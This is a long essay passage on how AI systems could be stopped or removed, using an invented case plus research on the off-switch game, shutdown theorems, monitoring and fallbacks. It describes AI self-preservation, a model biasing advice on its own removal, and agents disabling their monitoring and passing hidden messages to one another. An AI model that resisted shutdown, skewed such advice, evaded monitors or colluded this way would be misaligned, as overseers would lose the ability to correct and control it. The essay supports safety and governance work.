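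These limits would do little good if officials could still use export controls to shut down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have applied to the June order, because the order concerned a way around a model's safeguards, not a model acting against its developer's intentions. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls for this purpose, an official who lacked the evidence required by the new law could rely on them instead.

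## How the system itself can affect the decision

The executives and officials who might stop the invented system may be using it while they decide. It drafts the company's reports, plans the hospital group's staffing and answers questions about what would happen without it. An AI system can stand in the way of its own removal by being useful, by shaping what its overseers believe, or by acting against the stop:

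| What the system does | In the invented case | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | The hospital group can't sort referrals without it | Good results and satisfied customers |
| Influences its overseers' beliefs | It writes the report on what removal would cost | A reasonable report that may lean one way |
| Acts against the stop | It interferes with an attempt to switch it off | A broken rule, and perhaps a record of the breach |

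Only the last of these is an offence. A useful system can become hard to remove without intending to, and people may defend a system they have grown fond of even if it doesn't encourage them to.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction that the International AI Safety Report makes between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the system works around its overseers or opposes them. A company may slowly stop understanding its own decisions without ever having an incident to investigate, such as catching a system opposing its overseers.

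### When the system advises on its own removal

Suppose the executives now accept the testers' estimate of a 9% risk of disaster. This is above the 5% removal threshold in the earlier example, so they should remove the system. They ask the system to write a report on the transition, which puts the cost of removal at $100 billion, twice the earlier figure. This raises the threshold to 10%, so they keep the system.

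An AI system that helps write the report on its own removal could bias the decision without stating anything false or even mentioning the danger. For example, it could estimate that a benefits office needs a year to train new clerks when six months is just as likely.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines this kind of bad advice. A misaligned adviser tries to prevent the shutdown of an AI system by raising practical-sounding concerns, such as transition risks, sunk costs or users' dependence. An aligned adviser weighs the decision on its merits and offers to help with the change. But transition risks are real and an honest adviser would mention them too, so nobody could tell from one report which kind of adviser had written it.

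The company could look for a pattern instead. It could give the system the same facts many times, sometimes saying they are about the system itself and sometimes saying they are about a competitor's product. If the system recommended removing the competitor's product in 60 of 100 reports but recommended its own removal in only 30 of 100, its advice would be biased. This wouldn't prove intent, since training a system on reports that managers liked could have the same effect. An even-handed result would be weak evidence of honesty, because this system behaves better when it can detect a test. Having a person write the report would be safer, if the company still employs someone who can.

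### The off-switch game

Many researchers worry that a capable system would resist being shut down even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. The AI researcher Stuart Russell sums up the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays on.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to find out when a system would let a human switch it off. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much good or harm it would do a human. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the best result for the human, and being off has a value of zero.

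Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot does better by waiting for a human's decision because the human stops the bad actions and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. The robot leaves the off switch alone because it can learn from the human's choice, so it doesn't have to be obedient.

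The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by waiting, and would bypass a human who might make a mistake.

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without acting to prevent it. The robot that waits is corrigible, but the result also depends on the human. Suppose the human has come to rely on the robot and fails to stop a bad action with probability q. Waiting is then worth

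0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 4q

If the human lets half of the bad actions through, waiting is worth 4. If the human lets them all through, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, even though the robot still asks permission and the switch still works. Corrigibility therefore protects people only if they are still willing to press the switch.

People can also err by stopping good actions. If the human does this with probability r, waiting is worth 6(1 − r) − 4q. With both error rates at 0.5, that is 1, so a robot acting only in the human's interests would do better to bypass the human. Sometimes this is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a system could also wrongly conclude that it should bypass executives whom it considers confused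 or badly informed.

Later papers relax the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the human may each know things the other doesn't, and the robot may then avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. The invented system handles far more of its customers' data than any executive could read, so it would often know things the executives don't.

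### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The robot in the off-switch game is trying to serve the human, but engineers may not know how to build a system that reliably does so. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, therefore asks only for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest even such an agent is hard to build.

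According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. This holds if the agent's preferences are consistent in several ordinary ways, it thinks at least one step ahead, and it doesn't object to interfering with the button as such.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have one. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts and which prefers more facts to fewer. It might discover from zero to five facts in either a short run before shutdown or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a short run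 to two in a long one. Reasoning this way, Thornley shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button.

The Third Theorem is about patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, but expects to be off tomorrow. If it could spend today preventing the shutdown and then discover 101 facts tomorrow, it would give up the 50 facts it could discover today. A more patient agent would give up even more to prevent the shutdown.

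Patience also makes an agent useful. The freight firm in the invented case pays for a system that plans weeks ahead, which a system that cared only about the next few seconds could not do. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a more patient agent is also willing to sacrifice more to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to what engineers might change, because the conclusion might not apply to an agent that violates one of the theorems' conditions. The obvious change is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. But engineers couldn't tell whether it had learned a general aversion or only an aversion to the kinds of interference that came up in training. They also couldn't tell whether the aversion would hold when the agent had much more to gain from interfering.

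Thornley has also explored agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in whichever run they got. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can make an agent much less useful. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 11, the agent averages six coins when it could get 11 by always taking the long run.

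Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show a danger of catastrophe. They describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request can change what it does. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather keep the disgusting thing it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, they probably know of something bad that will happen if it continues, so an agent that cares even moderately about their wishes would have good reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

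The disagreement is mainly over how much concern for human wishes training will produce, and whether that concern will hold up in new situations. The proofs can't settle either question. Thorstad's reply works well when people make a clear request, but in the invented case they haven't. The testers want to stop the system and the executives don't, so a system that faithfully followed its operator's wishes would keep running.

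### Whether present systems want to stay on

Some models have acted against attempts to stop or monitor them, both in tests (for example, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026) and in incidents in 2026 (for example, ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This doesn't mean that these models have a stable aim of staying on, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

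Whether a model shows self-preserving behaviour depends heavily on how its prompt is worded. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts led 10 of 12 models to use more language about self-preservation, while prompts that constrained how the models could describe themselves suppressed it in most of them. The paper attributes this language to training on human writing, in which people facing death plead and justify themselves. Thorstad cites Google DeepMind researchers who found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. The models also stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to survive.

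Models that keep working after a stop request may simply be trying to finish their task. Biyani and colleagues found that some models put their unfinished task first even after confirming that the request was genuine, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that calling such agents "rogue" treats them as people and hides more important issues.

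*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) treats self-preservation as a real tendency, because pursuing almost any goal competently can produce it. But it also says that researchers designed some of the best-known tests to draw out rare behaviour, often by leaving the model no acceptable alternative, and that today's models can't plan well enough to do much about their own survival. The claim about planning already looks dated, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although survival doesn't seem to have been their motive.

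Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards self-preservation but comes from a few narrow experiments, not that the probability is low. The studies covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier. They add that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours may always carry unacceptable risks, so strong evidence might not arrive even if the danger were real.

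If current models resist being stopped mainly because they are confused or too focused on finishing a task, the problem is much easier for engineers to fix than if the models were defending themselves. Clearer instructions and a way to verify who sent them would help. Every model that Biyani and colleagues tested was less likely to stop, on at least one set of tasks, when it couldn't verify the request. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. A hospital needs a system that stops for its operator but ignores stop requests from strangers.

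An overzealous agent could still do harm after someone has told it to stop. Even a system with no aims of its own can be too useful to remove, or can give advice that leans towards keeping it in use.

### Systems that seek their own shutdown

Thornley wants agents that neither prevent nor cause their own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) instead develops an earlier idea of making shutdown the system's main goal. Useful work would be its second goal, for when it can't achieve the first.

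Engineers would surround the system with two barriers, an outer one as strong as they could make it and a deliberately weaker inner one with a shutdown button just beyond it. They would design the inner barrier so that any ability that worried them would be enough to get through it. A system without such abilities couldn't reach the button and would do the work people gave it, but a system that gained one would get through, press the button and shut down.

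A system that stops on its own is appealing in the invented case because nobody would have to convince the executives. Conitzer notes that the usual approach, letting people switch the system off, works only if they can judge when to do so and then act on that judgment. They might instead be "tempted to continue reaping the benefits".

But people would still decide what happened next, as they would after any automatic pause, and this is one of Conitzer's main worries. The operators might strengthen the inner barrier a little and turn the system back on. That could be reasonable if they first studied how the system had got through and learned something reassuring. If they did it immediately, the safeguard would have achieved nothing. Conitzer fears that competing companies might keep strengthening the barrier to get the work done, until they had a dangerous system that still couldn't reach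 the button. In the invented case, a proper investigation might take weeks, but the hospital group would be asking for its referrals within hours.

Conitzer also describes a system that fails for years to reach its shutdown button, while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then one day succeeds. The operators could go back to an earlier, less capable system. But if the later system reached the button because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier ones might be able to shut themselves down too. Conitzer suggests barriers that a system will get through either immediately or never, so that any shutdown happens before people depend on it.

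The system might also look for a destructive way to shut itself down, or first make large changes to the world to make sure the shutdown works. Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI, but it needs strong assumptions, including that the engineers have anticipated every dangerous ability and that people would immediately stop building stronger systems once one had shut itself down. An operator that could be trusted to stop would probably also listen to its testers.

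### Keeping retired models

A company can also try to make retirement less objectionable to a model's users and to the model itself. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, includes a promise to keep the weights of models the company has released or uses heavily itself. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it has about future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on them.

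Anthropic gives safety as one reason for being careful about replacing models. In its tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Its other reasons are the loss to researchers and to people who value a particular model and, "most speculatively", the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Preserving a model instead of deleting it could make several parties more willing to accept its removal. Users lose access but know that the model still exists, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models available again. Executives can approve a removal more easily if they can undo it. The model may also have less reason to resist. Suppose it acts as if staying in service is worth 10, storage with some chance of return is worth 6, and deletion is worth 0. It would then give up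 as much as 10 to avoid deletion but only 4 to avoid storage.

Storing a system's weights can reassure it only if it values its own continued existence. An agent that wants to finish a task gains nothing from stored weights if the task stays undone, and unfinished work is one of the reasons models have given for not stopping. Even a system that valued its existence might not identify with its weights. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) discusses other possibilities, including a single running copy and the character that the model plays. Storing the weights would not reassure a system that cared about the running copy.

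Anthropic first tried the interviews on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement. Sonnet 3.6 asked the company to standardise the interviews and to help users more when they had come to value a model, and Anthropic did both. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under the commitments, on 5 January 2026. Opus 3 said in its interviews that it was at peace with retiring but that it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and left the model available to all paying subscribers.

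Anthropic admits that the interviews are an imperfect guide, because a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. An interview would also give a dangerous model another chance to influence the people deciding its future. The interviewers could still record its objections, provided that someone else decided whether to go ahead with the removal.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's original commitments excellent first steps but said much remained to be done, especially on keeping older models accessible. Anthropic says the cost of keeping them accessible rises roughly in line with the number of models, and it has not promised every model the treatment Opus 3 received.

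Continued access suits a harmless model that people love, but it would defeat the purpose of removing the invented system, because every paying customer could still use it. Anthropic's commitments include no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Keeping such a model's weights in secure storage would let researchers study what went wrong, but somebody could steal them, and a later chief executive could put the system back into service. The commitments don't specify who would have to agree to its return.

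## Preparing and carrying out a removal

Suppose the chief executive in the invented case finally orders the system's removal while thousands of organisations are using it and many of its agents are partway through a task. The company's staff have to find every copy, cut off access, halt the agents, warn the people who depend on the system and move them to something else. They also have to save the evidence and decide what would have to change before the system could return.

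### Finding every copy

The company can identify its paying customers from its billing records, but it can more easily miss copies of the system that others hold. Cloud companies that resell the system may keep its weights on their own servers, so *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to make these partners agree in advance to carry out a removal. Some customers will also have fine-tuned the system (trained it further on their own data), and those versions may keep running after the company shuts down the original. According to *The Law of Stop*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down every derivative model they controlled.

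The company's own uses may be the hardest to list. An engineer might have set up an agent to sort error reports every night and then moved to another job, leaving behind an agent that nobody remembers and that doesn't appear in any contract. IT departments sometimes look for forgotten uses with a "scream test", in which they switch something off briefly and wait for complaints. This works for error reports but would be reckless with hospital referrals.

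If a model's weights are available for download, the company can't recall them. *Deployment Corrections* leaves such models out of its scheme for this reason, but suggests that cloud companies could limit their use by refusing to host them, since those companies own most of the computing power needed to serve a large model to many people. Axios describes a more drastic proposal, from the Center for a New American Security, for chips that work only with valid authorisation. This would require cooperation between the countries that have access to advanced chips, and it wouldn't affect chips people already own.

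### Cutting access and halting agents

A company that hosts its own model can cut off customers within hours. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic as saying that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The formal letter came at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

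Agents are harder to stop cleanly. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where staff could intervene, and each leaves something running or unfinished:

| Where staff intervene | What they stop | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New instructions | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's use of that tool | The agent's program may try another tool |
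| The server that runs the agent's program | That copy of the program | Someone may start the program elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Answers to new requests | The agent's program, with some actions under way |
| The chips | Computing on chips that someone can block | Chips outside anyone's control |
| The power supply | Everything on that equipment | Damaged logs, and effects on other systems |

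None of these interventions can recall an email or reverse a payment. Staff will also need to act simultaneously in several places, which different companies may control.

An agent is easier to stop in one respect, because the model only produces text, such as a request to send an email, and an ordinary program carries out the request using credentials such as passwords and digital keys. If staff cancel those credentials, the agent can't send the email, whether or not the model cooperates. This works less well if the agent has found other credentials. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents.

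### Warning customers and saving evidence

*Deployment Corrections* recommends contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individuals. In the invented case, staff would phone the hospital group before emailing the freight firm. But a small clinic might use the system through another company's software. The operator may not know the clinic exists, and would have to rely on the software maker to pass on the warning.

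If the testers fear the system would act against its own removal, the company also has to be careful about how it sends the warnings. A system that reads the hospital group's email could find the plan there before the staff do.

Investigators will need the weights, the logs and a record of what each agent was doing. Cutting the power before saving these could destroy some of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the weights and operating data when officials order a stop.

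Repairs can also remove evidence. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that stored software packages. The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail on 4 July. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also cleared the messages. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the messages, although another team had seen an agent using them in late May.

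### Keeping the system off

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests after rebuilding the server. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages, and within days they were breaking into Hugging Face. The company had fixed the visible fault before it understood the cause. If it had first set conditions for resuming the tests, someone might have connected the server failure with the messages the other team had seen.

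A system can also come back by accident. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. About a week later, Tay started posting again, sending its followers the same message over and over. Microsoft said it had accidentally switched Tay on while testing it, and took it offline again the same day.

Tay came back online by mistake, although nobody had decided it was ready. This could happen because the working model, the account and the connection between them were still in place. Tay could do little more than embarrass its owner, but the same mistake with the invented system could put it back in charge of code at the bank. The company should therefore switch the system off, cancel its keys, store the weights apart from the machines that serve customers, and require two people to approve any restart, including a test.

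OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company resumed work after the July attack. It had paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. Some work needed only the new controls, and some stayed paused for longer. The invented company could also review each use separately, since sorting referrals and running code at the bank carry different risks.

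### The first full scheme

In September 2023, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams published *Deployment Corrections*, the first full scheme for responding when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Besides its range of measures, from user restrictions to decommissioning, the scheme has four stages, which it borrows from cybersecurity:

| Stage | What the developer does | In the invented case |
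|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Sets triggers, assigns authority and arranges fallbacks | The hospital group gets access to an older model |
| Monitoring and analysis | Looks for danger and separates real alarms from false ones | The testers' findings go to a named manager |
| Execution | Restricts or removes the model and tells those affected | Staff cut access and phone the hospital group |
| Recovery and follow-up | Repairs or retires the model and reviews what happened | Outside testers examine any proposed repair |

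A trigger is the evidence or event that the company has agreed justifies a stop. One of the paper's scenarios shows why the company should also decide in advance who can act on a trigger. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to what users asked. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that someone or something is hijacking the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. Later tests show that the model itself was taking over other copies to get more computing power.

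The team leader in this story can order a stop without anyone's permission. The paper compares this to the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker can pull to pause the line. Unlike an experienced worker who can see a loose part, the testers in the invented case see a pattern in test results. A cord would help them only if the plan treated such a pattern as grounds for at least a temporary stop.

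O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe several obstacles. Nobody can foresee every threat, and staff who get too many false alarms begin to ignore them. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can respond. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. A developer that withdraws its model may lose money, customers and its reputation. It may also face lawsuits, and less careful rivals may benefit from the withdrawal.

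Some of the paper's remedies are contractual. Many service contracts promise that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time, which could push a company to restore a dangerous model early. The paper suggests adding exceptions for emergencies. It also suggests that AI companies could share the losses from a withdrawal through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. The fund would need strict rules, because a company that expected others to pay for its withdrawals would have less reason to test its models carefully.

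The scheme's scenarios all involve visible trouble, such as strange answers or users getting dangerous information past a model's filters. The invented system gives good answers, so a company could adopt the four-stage scheme and still never start the third stage if its executives didn't believe the testers.

### What companies have built since

After the July attack, OpenAI built a faster way to stop its own training and tests. Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where possible, its written reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened these safeguards during its first pause for safety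 reasons.

The rule's best feature is that doubt leads to a pause. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas OpenAI's staff must show that an alert is harmless. People often explain alarms away. Before a gas leak killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed the alarms to a common fault, according to *The Law of Stop*. OpenAI's staff could make the same mistake, but the rule requires more than a plausible guess to keep going.

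The two half-hours could still add up to an hour, longer than Knight Capital's software took to cause its losses. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. It also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitoring may do less well against an attack that nobody has studied.

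A monitor can miss many attacks. Axios reports that in a test Anthropic published, the company's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. Researchers had designed these attacks to be difficult, so the figures don't give the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule also covers the company's own training and testing, where a pause mostly inconveniences OpenAI. For agents that customers use, OpenAI has described a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look at what the agent is doing. This helps when the user can see the problem and would suffer from it, but a programmer at the bank with a deadline may tell the agent to continue.

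According to *The Law of Stop*, Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* calls for developers to describe how they would go back to an earlier version or turn off a feature, and how long the change would take to reach every place where the product runs. A company that has never measured that time can't tell a regulator whether a removal would take an hour or a month.

### Why an abrupt stop can cause an accident

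On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, but a running locomotive kept pressure in its air brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

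The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine, but the engine was also keeping the train in place. Chemical plant operators routinely face this problem. A running plant may hold material at high pressure or in the middle of a reaction, so suddenly cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak the operator wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Automatic systems take over if a measurement passes a set limit, and many also move the plant to a safe state if they lose power.

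On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next. Under an 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway, if a train stopped on the line, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and put small explosive charges on the rail. The driver of the following train had to stop when he heard them explode. If no further signal came, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

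When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, the driver may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Passengers who don't know this may panic. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them. They saw little response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

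Cutting access can also interrupt an AI agent in the middle of an important task. Suppose an agent is moving a patient's appointment to another hospital, and the company cuts access after the agent has cancelled the old appointment but before it has booked the new one. The patient now has no appointment, and neither hospital knows. Before cutting access, the company could stop giving agents new tasks, let them finish short ones, and send staff a list of everything still open.

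If the agents are dangerous, this gentler method gives them extra time to do harm. The company can reduce this problem in advance by designing tasks so that they either finish completely or leave nothing changed, as banks do with transfers between accounts. Staff could then stop an agent at any moment without losing an appointment. For tasks that can't work this way, the company should decide beforehand which are safer to finish and which are safer to interrupt.

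### Safe fallbacks

McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a forced shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require anyone providing AI for an important service to have a quick, tested way to switch the service to a weaker but more trustworthy model, to ordinary software or to people. Hospitals already have a similar duty to keep backup power.

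At the bank, the fallback might be an older model that checks for cyberattacks. If the company learned that the new system was helping attackers, it would send the bank's requests to the older one, using instructions that staff had already adapted and tested. Human experts would watch more closely until the danger had passed. The bank would be somewhat less protected than usual, but better off than with no defence or with a system it couldn't trust.

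A fallback doesn't have to match the system it replaces. Suppose a national benefits service uses AI to handle 1 million claims a day, and that a simpler program and extra staff could handle 800,000. During a ten-day stop, 200,000 claims a day go unanswered, which leaves 2 million waiting. If the service can then handle 1.1 million a day, it reduces the backlog by 100,000 a day and clears it in 20 days. The size of the backlog depends heavily on the fallback:

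| Claims the fallback can handle each day | Waiting after ten days | Days needed to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 2 million | 20 |
| 500,000 | 5 million | 50 |
| None | 10 million | 100 |

In the first case, if staff handle claims in the order they arrive, the average delay over the 30 days is only about one day. The backlog rises to 2 million claims and falls back to zero, which adds up to 30 million days of waiting across 30 million claims. Staff could also put urgent claims first, so that a family with no money for food waits less than someone correcting an address.

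The same fallback would not be enough for a permanent removal. With 1 million new claims a day and the capacity to process only 800,000, the backlog would pass 70 million after a year. The service would have to hire more staff, find another system or reduce the number of claims it receives. After a few weeks, a company that prepared only for short stops may see no way to catch up except restarting the dangerous system.

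A good fallback could also sometimes lead people to agree on removal even when they disagree about how dangerous the system is. In the earlier example, the testers put the risk of disaster at about 9%, the executives put it at about 2%, and the threshold for removal was 5%. If fallbacks cut the cost of removal from $50 billion to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1%, and both groups should support removal.

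### Living wills for banks

Governments have tried to make large banks easier to remove. In the financial crisis of 2008, officials rescued several banks because they feared that a sudden collapse would harm everyone else. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required the largest American banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how each bank could fail in an orderly way. The plans must identify which services have to continue and show how they would be kept running.

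Regulators can reject a plan. In April 2016 they found the plans of five of the eight largest American banks were not credible. A bank that doesn't fix its plan can face higher capital requirements or limits on growth, and regulators can eventually make it sell parts of its business. A similar rule for AI could require a company to simplify its product, or stop taking on hospitals as customers, until the company could show how hospitals would manage without the product.

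The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 showed the limits of such plans. Swiss authorities had prepared for the bank's resolution, but they feared that using the plan would spread panic, so they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS with government support. They may have been right, but their decision shows that officials can have a workable plan for closing an institution and still find the moment too dangerous to use it. The executives in the invented case could feel the same about the hospital group, even if its fallback had seemed good when it was planned.

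### Objections to fallbacks

Spare capacity costs money every year, and most years nobody needs it. Suppose that fallbacks for the invented system cost $1 billion a year and would make a removal $40 billion cheaper. If there is a 5% chance each year that the company will have to remove the system, the fallbacks save $2 billion a year on average and are worth having. At a 1% chance, they save only $400 million, less than they cost. That calculation leaves out the disasters that an easier removal might prevent, and preventing them could justify the cost even at 1%. But few customers would buy enough protection voluntarily, because a customer such as the benefits office would pay for its spare clerks while much of the gain went to strangers.

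Unused capacity also decays as clerks forget the rules and an older model stops working with newer software. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores software code, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company then found that none of its five methods of backing up and copying data was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

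A more serious worry is that the fallback may have the same flaw as the system it replaces. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance computers on its first flight, in June 1996, both running the same faulty software. The backup failed a fraction of a second before the main computer, for the same reason, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. In the *Deployment Corrections* scenario about the hijacked requests, the company refuses to go back to its earlier models until it knows whether they would behave the same way.

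If the testers fear that the danger comes from how the company trains all its models, an older model might be a poor fallback because it could have the same flaw. Ordinary software or human staff would be much less likely to share it, but they would do less work. The hospital group might have staff handle urgent referrals and use an older model, with close checks, for the rest.

Fallbacks could even increase the total risk. Suppose a system has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and a fallback would let the company remove it in time in half of those cases. The fallback lowers the risk to 1%. But if executives feel so protected that they release a system three times as dangerous, the risk rises to 3%. *Deployment Corrections* raises a similar concern, that companies in a hurry will test less before release and rely on fixing problems later, though it finds evidence on both sides. A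 regulator could limit this by making companies justify each release as if no fallback existed.

Anyone who can stop a system can also misuse that power. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* also describes an AI agent that deleted its own files and gave its administrator's powers to a stranger who had merely changed their display name to match the owner's.

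The company can require proof of identity and a second person's approval, but each check slows an emergency stop. One compromise is to let any senior person on duty pause the system for an hour, but require more people to agree before anyone extends the pause or restarts the system. An attacker who stole one person's password could then disrupt service for an hour, which customers with working fallbacks should be able to survive.

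### Rehearsals and second suppliers

The video company Netflix offers some of the best evidence for rehearsals. It uses a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. In September 2014 Amazon, which hosts Netflix's servers, had to restart many machines at short notice. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers were restarted and 22 of those didn't come back online. Its automatic systems replaced them, and customers lost no service.

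The principle should carry over, although this is Netflix's account of its own success, and the company was practising for the loss of some servers rather than for working without a system it depended on. The benefits office could work without the AI for one day a month. Its clerks would keep their skills, managers would find uses of the system that nobody had listed, and the office would learn how many claims it could handle without the AI. The company could then give its executives a measurement of the disruption that removal would cause, instead of a guess or the system's own estimate.

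A drill can still give false confidence, because staff know when it will end and can put off difficult work until then. Other organisations are also running normally during a drill and can help, whereas in a real removal thousands of customers might need the same older model or temporary workers on the same day. Some drills should therefore involve many customers at once and last long enough for postponed work to become urgent.

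A second supplier is another fallback, which the Pentagon lacked when it relied on Claude alone for classified work. The backup has to come from a separate company to give much protection. OpenAI describes an outage of about 30 minutes that affected GPT-4.1, several GPT-5 models and o3 together, after a protective mechanism paused part of the process that assigns computing power to models. A customer who had kept an older OpenAI model as a backup might have had trouble with both the main model and the backup.

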